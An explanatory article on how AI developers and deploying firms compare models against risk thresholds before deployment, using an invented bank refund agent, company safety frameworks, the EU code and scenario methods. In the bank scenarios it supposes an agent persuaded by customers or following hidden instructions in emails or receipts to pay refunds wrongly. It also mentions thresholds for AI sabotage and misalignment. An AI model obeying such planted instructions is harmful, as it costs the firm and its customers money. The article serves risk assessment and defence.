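# How firms assess an AI model against their own risk thresholds before deployment

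## What it means for a model to exceed a firm's risk threshold

Before a firm releases an AI model or uses one in its own business, it has to judge how much harm the model might do and whether that is acceptable. Leading AI developers now write down in advance the most risk they will accept, called a risk threshold. A model exceeds the threshold when the firm's estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards, plus a margin for error, is above it. Developers make this judgement when they decide whether to release a model they have trained. Deploying firms make it when they decide whether to use a model, usually from a supplier, in their own work or products.

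### The comparison

Take an invented bank. It plans to let an AI agent, a model that acts through other software as well as writing replies, handle 1,000,000 customer requests a year. Refunds average $200, and the agent can issue them unaided, with no member of staff approving the payment. (All the bank's figures are invented.)

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, which is the definition the US standards agency NIST uses in *Framing Risk* (2023). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that general business standards also count possible gains as risk, while safety standards count only harm. The narrower sense suits a threshold better because mixing benefits into the estimate would hide the harm. Benefits still matter when the firm decides how much harm it would accept.

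Suppose the agent would wrongly pay a refund in one request out of 200, making 5,000 wrong payments a year and losing $1,000,000. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk without safeguards, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. The bank then adds an automatic check against the customer's transaction record, which stops four in five wrong payments. The remaining 1,000 cost $200,000 a year. This is the residual risk, which the bank should compare with its threshold.

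The bank does not know that the check stops four in five, however. It has an estimate from some tests. If the check really stops only two in five, 3,000 wrong payments get through and the loss is $600,000. So the bank has to ask whether

estimated residual risk + allowance for uncertainty > threshold

and here the allowance would be $400,000, twice the estimate itself. Any threshold between $200,000 and $600,000 gives one answer on the bank's best guess and the opposite answer once the bank allows for being wrong about the check.

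Developers make a similar allowance, though rarely in dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for safety margins, which are gaps a firm leaves between its test criterion and its threshold to allow for error and change. OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out.

A yearly average can hide how severe individual losses could be. A one-in-ten chance of a single $2,000,000 fraud has the same expected cost as 1,000 wrong refunds of $200, but a bank might well tolerate the refunds and refuse the risk of the fraud. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), regulators in other industries seem to have dealt with this problem by setting several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one number, at least where deaths are at stake.

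A risk threshold is more specific than a risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board (2013), an international body that sets standards for financial supervision, describes appetite as the total level and types of risk a firm will take on, within its capacity, to achieve its objectives and business plan. "We have little appetite for customer losses" is too vague for a firm to decide whether to switch the agent on, but a threshold, such as a ceiling on the yearly loss from wrong refunds, would be specific enough. For comparison, the US aviation threshold for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Terminology varies. Koessler and colleagues note that some business standards call the threshold itself the appetite, and NIST uses the term "risk tolerance".

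Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen it, and that setting the threshold beforehand prevents them from adjusting it to fit. They concede that a firm that cannot move its threshold has more reason to understate its risk estimate. The bank's staff, for example, could leave the threshold alone and assume that the check works well. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the evidence behind the estimate.

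Firms sometimes use marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, in place of residual risk. If the bank's own staff already pay 800 refunds a year in error, then the agent's 1,000 errors add only 200, or $40,000. This figure is useful, but it depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. If every developer measures only the increase from the last release, total risk can rise a long way without any single comparison showing it. A firm that plans to judge marginal risk should therefore say so, and name the baseline, when it sets the threshold.

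### Why a capability score is not yet a risk

Tests of AI models mostly measure what a model can do. Suppose the bank's agent resolves 95% of practice requests correctly. To estimate its losses in dollars, the bank would also need to know whether the other 5% are refunds wrongly paid or wrongly refused, how many real customers will try to cheat, whether the payment software caps the amount, and how soon anyone would notice a run of bad payments. Two banks could therefore face very different losses from the same agent.

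The gap between capability and risk is just as wide for the dangers that worry developers. A model that can help a scientist design a medicine may also be able to help a terrorist design a toxin, and without that ability this route to harm does not exist. But Koessler and colleagues note that the risk also depends on, among other things, how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. In 2024 they found that companies setting limits on capability seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Limits set this way can be too strict. They can also miss risks that, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights.

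Developers rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found such thresholds in nine. Developers use them because testers can check whether a model completes a task, whereas direct estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are still highly unreliable, according to Koessler and colleagues. A capability threshold is a good proxy for a level of risk only if somebody has worked out how the ability would lead to harm, and how often. The amount of computing used in training is an even cruder proxy. EU law uses it as a first filter, presuming "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

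### The five stages of risk management

Comparing risk against a threshold is an established step in risk management, a process much older than AI. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, broadly following ISO 31000, the international standard on the subject.

1. Planning. The firm settles which system and which use it is judging, and writes down the criteria for an acceptable risk. The bank's ceiling on refund losses belongs here.
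2. Identification. The firm looks for sources of harm and the events they could lead to. The bank might list a customer who lies about a charge, an email with hidden instructions for the agent, and a fault that pays the same refund twice.
3. Analysis. The firm gathers evidence, test results included, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Evaluation. The firm compares the estimates with the criteria from the planning stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
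5. Mitigation. The firm reduces the risk until it is acceptable. If the bank stops the agent from paying more than $50 unaided, it has changed the residual risk and must go back to analysis.

A model that exceeds the firm's threshold during evaluation may still be deployed later. Usually the firm adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, and it abandons or postpones the plan only if it can't find good enough safeguards. Insurance would be a poor substitute because it could spare the bank most of its $200,000 without making wrong payments any less frequent. Ziosi and colleagues don't count such transfers of risk as mitigation for that reason.

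The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows much the same order. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, then compare the estimates with criteria they have set in advance.

Setting limits before testing is harder with general-purpose models. To plan an assessment, a firm has to name the use it is judging, but a developer's model may end up in thousands of products. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a tension between setting objectives early and revising them as the firm learns more. If the bank discovers halfway through testing that the agent reveals account details, it will have to write a criterion for that harm after seeing some of the results. A criterion written then gives less protection than one set before testing, but it is better than having none.

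### The developer's judgement and the deploying firm's

A developer judges whether a release's risk to the world is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to weighing benefits against costs "from the perspective of the world at large" and covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's newer governance framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

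If the bank's agent wrongly paid an average refund on all million requests, the bank would lose $200 million over a year. It might not survive the scandal, yet the loss would be only a fifth of the lower of OpenAI's two dollar figures. Developers also work on lesser harms, and OpenAI states that its safety measures cover many of them. But a finding that a model is below the developer's catastrophic thresholds provides almost no information about how the model would handle refunds.

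A deploying firm asks a narrower question: whether it, its customers and its regulators can tolerate the risks of one particular use. Koessler and colleagues separate risks to society from risks to the company itself, which may be financial, legal or reputational. The bank has to consider both. It loses money when it pays refunds it should not have paid, its customers lose money when it wrongly refuses refunds, and its supervisors will expect it to explain both kinds of error.

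A model can pass its developer's risk assessment and fail that of a firm deploying it. Suppose a model gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks but grants a refund to any customer who insists firmly enough. Its developer has no catastrophic risk that would justify holding it back. A bank should not let it issue refunds, but might safely let it draft replies for staff to approve, because the deploying firm judges a particular use rather than the model as a whole.

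A model that its developer considers too risky to release without robust restrictions may also fall within another firm's risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade developers on safety, describes models from the first half of 2026 that their makers judged too consequential to release without such restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for under $50 a run. A bank that confined such a model to its refund system might find the residual risk well within its own limit, but Anthropic had to consider everyone else who would gain access.

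NIST points out that developers often have no information about how a system will be used, while the firms deploying it may not realise that their use carries risks the developer did not consider. Developers and deployers may also measure risk differently. The roles overlap in practice. Microsoft and Google both build models and sell products that run on them, and a company that uses its own model internally has to judge the risk as both developer and deployer.

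### How written thresholds came into AI

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping had risk thresholds decades before anyone proposed them for AI. AI developers began adopting them in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a level without those safeguards in place. The following month, the UK government advised developers to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause.

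At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks showing when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve with published policies.

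The practice was voluntary at first but is now partly a legal requirement. GovAI says the company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) cited the Californian law and the EU code when it announced its governance framework in May.

Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had published and updated frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. It also found that the published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and that all five companies except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

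## Setting the threshold before the results are in

A firm that sets its threshold before testing has to decide how much risk is too much without knowing how its model will perform. Regulators and firms in older industries make this decision in several ways, and most thresholds in use combine more than one.

### Ways of choosing a threshold

A regulator or firm can name the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. In aviation, the limit for each possible catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. European regulators explain in their guidance on certifying large aeroplanes that this figure came from accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all such failures combined was one in ten million per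 flight-hour. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them to get one in a billion for each.

A limit like this applies equally to every manufacturer, and outsiders can check the calculation. But a developer choosing an acceptable chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has no accident record to start from. It also has to choose the unit of risk carefully. If each request to a model carried a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the bank's million requests a year would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, while a developer serving a billion requests a day should expect an average of one catastrophe a day.

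Under UK nuclear regulation, a plant's risk of the gravest accidents is broadly unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Operators must also reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which in UK law means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator pursues this duty mainly for risks between the two figures.

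Suppose the bank could halve its $200,000 of wrong refunds with a second check costing $30,000 a year. Under the UK rule it would have to buy the check, even if $200,000 were already within its limit. It could turn down a check that cost $2 million and saved the same $100,000. A firm can apply the rule without a reliable estimate of its total risk, because it only has to compare the cost of each precaution with its effect. But where every effective precaution is very expensive, the rule alone would permit a very high risk, so the UK pairs it with a limit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is close to the UK rule, but OpenAI has not published an upper limit.

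A firm could instead start from the loss it can bear. The bank knows its capital and profits, so it can work out this figure more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. But the figure leaves out losses to other people. A developer cannot lose more than the company is worth, however many people its model harms, so a limit based on its own finances would be far too loose.

Weighing costs against benefits helps a firm avoid rejecting a small risk that comes with a large gain. But suppose the agent would save the bank $3 million a year in staff time. On a simple cost-benefit test, the bank could accept almost $3 million a year in losses, including losses to customers who gain nothing from the savings. A firm that wants to launch also has an incentive to overestimate the benefits. Developers still take benefits into account. Anthropic commits to explaining in its regular risk reports whether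 a model's benefits justify its risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept weaker protection against theft of a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing the model openly outweigh the risks.

### The case for and against marginal risk

The argument for judging marginal risk is that a firm controls only the difference its own decision makes. If attackers can already get the same help from a freely available model, withholding another one protects nobody. All three developers allow for this argument to some extent. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges residual risk from misuse. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

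OpenAI's framework contains a more guarded clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. When OpenAI adopted the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

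In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. The bank's own standards could weaken in a similar way if it allowed each new version of the agent 300 more errors a year than the last. Over six upgrades, annual errors could rise from 1,000 to 2,800 without any upgrade failing. GovAI adds that a company whose release depends on its marginal risk being small has an incentive to understate that risk.

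If the baseline moves with each release, a new model can look harmless because it adds little risk beyond the last one. A developer that compares its model with a rival's latest release may be comparing it with a model that the rival justified in the same way. Fixing the baseline to a date avoids this. OpenAI measures some biological capabilities against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures one of its own against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

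Anthropic has tried to limit the damage through disclosure. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Disclosure makes the reasoning easier to criticise but does not limit the total risk.

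### The bank's two thresholds

The bank sets one threshold for ordinary losses and another for disasters. The expected loss from the agent must be no more than $500,000 a year, and the chance of losing over $5 million in a year must be no more than 1%. (These figures are invented too.) The bank chose the $500,000 by weighing losses against savings, and the $5 million based on how large a loss it could absorb in one year.

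If $200 errors were the only loss, the limit on expected loss would allow

$500,000 ÷ $200 = 2,500 errors a year,

or 0.25% of the million requests. The bank does not use 0.25% as its pass mark, because real customers may be craftier than its testers and the supplier may change the model. It applies a safety margin of 2.5, so the agent has to achieve an error rate of 0.1% or less in testing, with its safeguards switched on. That is 1,000 errors a year.

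The bank's best estimate is that exactly 1,000 of the agent's errors get past the automatic check, so the agent just passes. The margin protects the bank if the true rate is up to two and a half times the estimate. It does not cover the pessimistic case, in which the check stops only two in five wrong payments and 3,000 errors get through, three times the estimate. To guard against that case, the bank would need either a margin of three, which the agent would fail, or better evidence about the check.

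Scattered mistakes are unlikely to breach the $5 million limit, since it would take 25,000 of them in a year. A fault that repeats itself or a trick that spreads among fraudsters could breach it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a criminal group finds such a trick and takes $6 million. This raises the expected loss by $120,000 to $320,000, which is still below the $500,000 limit. But the bank will accept only a 1% chance of losing over $5 million, so it can't launch the agent as it stands. A cap on the total that the agent can pay out in a day might solve the problem, even though it wouldn't make individual refunds more accurate.

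Both thresholds cover only the bank's losses. Wrongly refusing a refund costs the bank nothing directly, so an agent that refused every request would pass both tests. The bank therefore needs a separate limit for wrong refusals that takes customers' losses into account.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A developer can't convert a test score into a chance of catastrophe as simply as the bank can multiply its error count by $200. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in 2024 that developers first define a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. One risk threshold they give as an example would limit how much an AI model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The developer would work backwards from that limit, using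 a risk model of how attacks lead to losses, to find the level of hacking ability at which the risk becomes too high.

Capability thresholds are easier to test, but only a risk threshold refers directly to the harm people want to avoid. A developer that sets capability thresholds without a risk threshold cannot show that they are at the right level. It may have chosen them because the abilities sounded alarming, or because its current models fell below them.

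Risk estimates that are too unreliable to decide a release may also be too unreliable to set the capability threshold. This is a fair concern, but developers are under less pressure at the earlier stage. A developer can set a capability threshold months before a launch, invite outsiders to challenge its assumptions, and revise the estimate before anyone knows which model the threshold will delay. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds, and that these thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve.

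Safeguards need thresholds of their own. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a firm pairs a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model reaches a certain level on the indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the firm should be able to show that the pair keeps residual risk within its limit. The bank can calculate the match:

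share of errors the check must stop = 1 − (0.1% ÷ error rate before the check).

At the current error rate of 0.5%, the check must stop 80% of wrong payments. If a new version of the agent made errors in 1% of requests, the check would have to stop 90% of wrong payments. Without its limit on expected loss, the bank would have no particular reason to demand 80% rather than 60%.

### How three developers word their thresholds

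The three developers publish capability thresholds, but none publishes the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. The thresholds differ in what they cover and in what the company must do when a model reaches one.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of threshold | A capability, or a way of using AI, that calls for stronger safeguards | High: significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical: opens a new route with no ready precedent | Critical: the least ability needed to cause severe harm. Tracked: a lower level, for significant harm |
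| Areas covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| What follows | The company's own planned safeguards, with stronger measures recommended to the whole industry | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | An assessment of whether safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable |

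The thresholds for biological weapons are open to interpretation. Anthropic has one for systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they could not have had from older tools. Neither company attaches a number to "significantly" or "meaningful", so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

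Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more exact. To meet it, a model must be able to replace a specialist with expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have. It must do so for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the weapon must be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Assessors still need judgement to apply these criteria.

Both companies use rates of progress to set their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes the case where AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress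 into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Although this threshold is numerical, Anthropic redefined it in February 2026 and revised it in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research while other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because it is concerned about runaway acceleration. The reasoning is coherent, but a company that answers such questions as its models improve loses some of the protection that deciding in advance provides.

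Google DeepMind leaves the most to judgement at the final step. It may still deploy a model that reaches a critical level if it finds the residual risk acceptable, and it admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

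OpenAI's Critical level formally carries the strictest consequence, since the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework wasn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

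### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and split its policy into two parts with version 3.0. The first part lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second lists measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, while its recommendation for the industry would probably require security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

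Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found that some of the measures it had foreseen might be impossible for one company alone. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against theft of model weights, the model's trained parameters, is "currently not possible".

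Anthropic's other reason applies to every capability threshold. It had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and had hoped to use those moments to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

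GovAI reports another justification: the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Koessler and colleagues had warned of the same temptation.

Critics have good grounds for concern. GovAI argues that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have given the world a credible warning, which a published report does not. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. Some people felt misled because they had understood the original promise as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

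The promise had always been conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second widened this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. Its analysts disliked the change at first but came to prefer an openly conditional policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place.

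Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Outside those cases, it could find that a model has crossed a threshold, report that its safeguards fall short of the industry-wide recommendation, and release the model anyway because it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Crossing a threshold still triggers some safeguards and a public explanation, but these are not risk thresholds in the strict sense, because Anthropic does not commit to stopping when a model reaches them.

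### Safety margins and the EU code

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set their thresholds by defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify (Measure 4.1). The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, though the developer may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached.

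The code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework has a set of tiers for each. For other risks, a developer may use different criteria if tiers would not suit. For every risk, it must explain and justify how it uses its tiers or other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

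The developer must also include a safety margin that allows for changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people find ways around. The bank's margin of 2.5 has to cover much the same things. Measure 4.1 does not set the size of the margin or the level of risk that counts as acceptable, so a developer could define tiers that are measurable but much too permissive.

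Anthropic's experience suggests why the code contains no number. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. The company could not confidently predict how far a model was from the dangerous level, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

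Google DeepMind handles the margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It can also adjust the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but it means the company changes the threshold after seeing the results.

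### How the published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

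Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that does not state its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that an explicit tolerance makes it visible when a company weakens its standards.

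The study includes a check on whether the criteria are too demanding. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could therefore improve their oversight considerably by copying one another, but they would find much less to copy when deciding how much risk to accept.

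The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They took their criteria from a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped propose. The results also predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's 34% was for the policy that still implied a pause, and Google DeepMind had not yet added its tracked levels.

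## Estimating harm from scenarios

The bank can't compare the agent against its two thresholds without an expected loss in dollars and a probability of a disastrous year. Test scores alone can't provide these figures, so firms use risk scenarios, which describe chains of events leading from a model's use to a specific harm.

### Finding the scenarios

In a structured what-if session, people who know different parts of a system go through it step by step and ask what could go wrong. The bank would invite the engineers who connected the agent to the payment software, its fraud investigators, and the staff who currently handle refunds. Sessions are inexpensive and cover deliberate misuse as well as faults, but participants can identify only the problems they can imagine. Investigators used to human fraudsters may not think of a receipt with hidden instructions for the agent.

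Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, depends less on imagination. The team lists each component, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure. For payment software, most of the list is paying twice, paying the wrong account, or not paying at all. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, which may respond differently to the same request depending on how it is worded. The method also tends to miss harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, an agent that follows instructions in a receipt may be doing what its developer trained it to do.

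A team can also start from a harm, such as a loss of over $5 million in a year, and work backwards through what would have to happen first. This focuses effort on the worst outcomes, but the team finds only routes to the harms it started with. A bank that starts from refund losses will not discover that the agent reveals account details. The method misses more harms with a general-purpose model, because such a model can cause harms unrelated to the job the firm gave it.

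Incident databases, which collect reports of past harm, can reveal events that nobody had imagined. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, found that AI incident reports were still too scarce for statistical analysis. The reports also become outdated quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. People were still heavily involved in directing that attack. By November, Anthropic had uncovered a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A firm that had built its scenarios from the earlier case would have overestimated how much human labour such attacks need.

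Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They consider the methods for doing so immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what software they connect it to.

A firm that lists scenarios soon has more than it can analyse. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations. They narrow these to nine by discarding unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favouring attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to make easier. They acknowledge that this biases the selection towards familiar attacks and away from new ones, such as an AI agent spreading malicious software among driverless cars. They think the bias may be justified over a 12-month horizon,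 since new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. It is harder to justify for a model that will be in use for years.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. The analyst finds the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities along the path to it, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

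The bank's most worrying scenario is that someone finds a repeatable way to trigger refunds. It puts the chance that an organised group makes a serious attempt in a given year at 50%. If that happens, it estimates a 25% chance that the group finds a trick that works, and then a 40% chance that nobody at the bank notices until the losses are large. (These figures are invented.) The chance of the full sequence is

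0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

A group that made 5,000 false claims a week for eight weeks, at $200 each, would take $8 million. The expected loss is therefore 5% of $8 million, or $400,000 a year. Before analysing the fraud, the bank had assumed 2% and $6 million. The bank now assumes no protection against the fraud, because fraudsters using accounts with genuine charges could get past the automatic check on transaction records. It leaves out the branches in which staff notice the fraud early, because those losses would be small.

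A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. If a harm needs several causes together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst works out the chance that none of them occurs and subtracts it from one. The bank could have reached its 25% this way. Suppose the group has a 15% chance of finding a form of words that persuades the agent, and a 12% chance of getting hidden instructions past it. The chance that at least one works is

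1 − (0.85 × 0.88) = 0.25.

Simply adding the two would give 27%, because it counts the cases where both tricks work twice.

The formula is correct only if the two tricks succeed or fail independently, and they probably don't, because an agent that falls for persuasion may well fall for hidden instructions too. In the extreme case, where hidden instructions work only on an agent that persuasion would also fool, the chance that at least one trick works is just 15%.

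### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause of this kind. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. The bank could add a node for whether the agent is easy to fool, and give that a 25% chance. Suppose the group would find a trick 70% of the time if the agent is easy to fool and 10% of the time if it isn't. The overall chance is

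(0.25 × 0.7) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.25,

the same as before. The network becomes more useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose the bank hires testers who would find a trick 90% of the time if the agent is easy to fool, and 30% of the time otherwise. If they find one, the chance that the agent is easy to fool rises from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.5.

The group's chance of finding a trick then rises to 40%, and the yearly chance of the large fraud rises from 5% to 8%. If the testers find nothing, the yearly chance of the fraud falls to about 2.5%, which is still above the bank's limit of 1%.

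Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to quantify developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. They object that most of these thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities. A network could combine test results, reports on attackers' behaviour and expert opinion, and analysts could update it as the evidence changed.

Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or break into a system. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They gathered evidence that could inform such nodes. In one study they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in personalised phishing emails that AI produced automatically. Emails from human experts did about as well, while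 ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

Those results can show how the arithmetic would work. If half of all employees had a filter that good, the share who clicked would be

(0.5 × 54%) + (0.5 × 2.75% × 54%) = about 28%.

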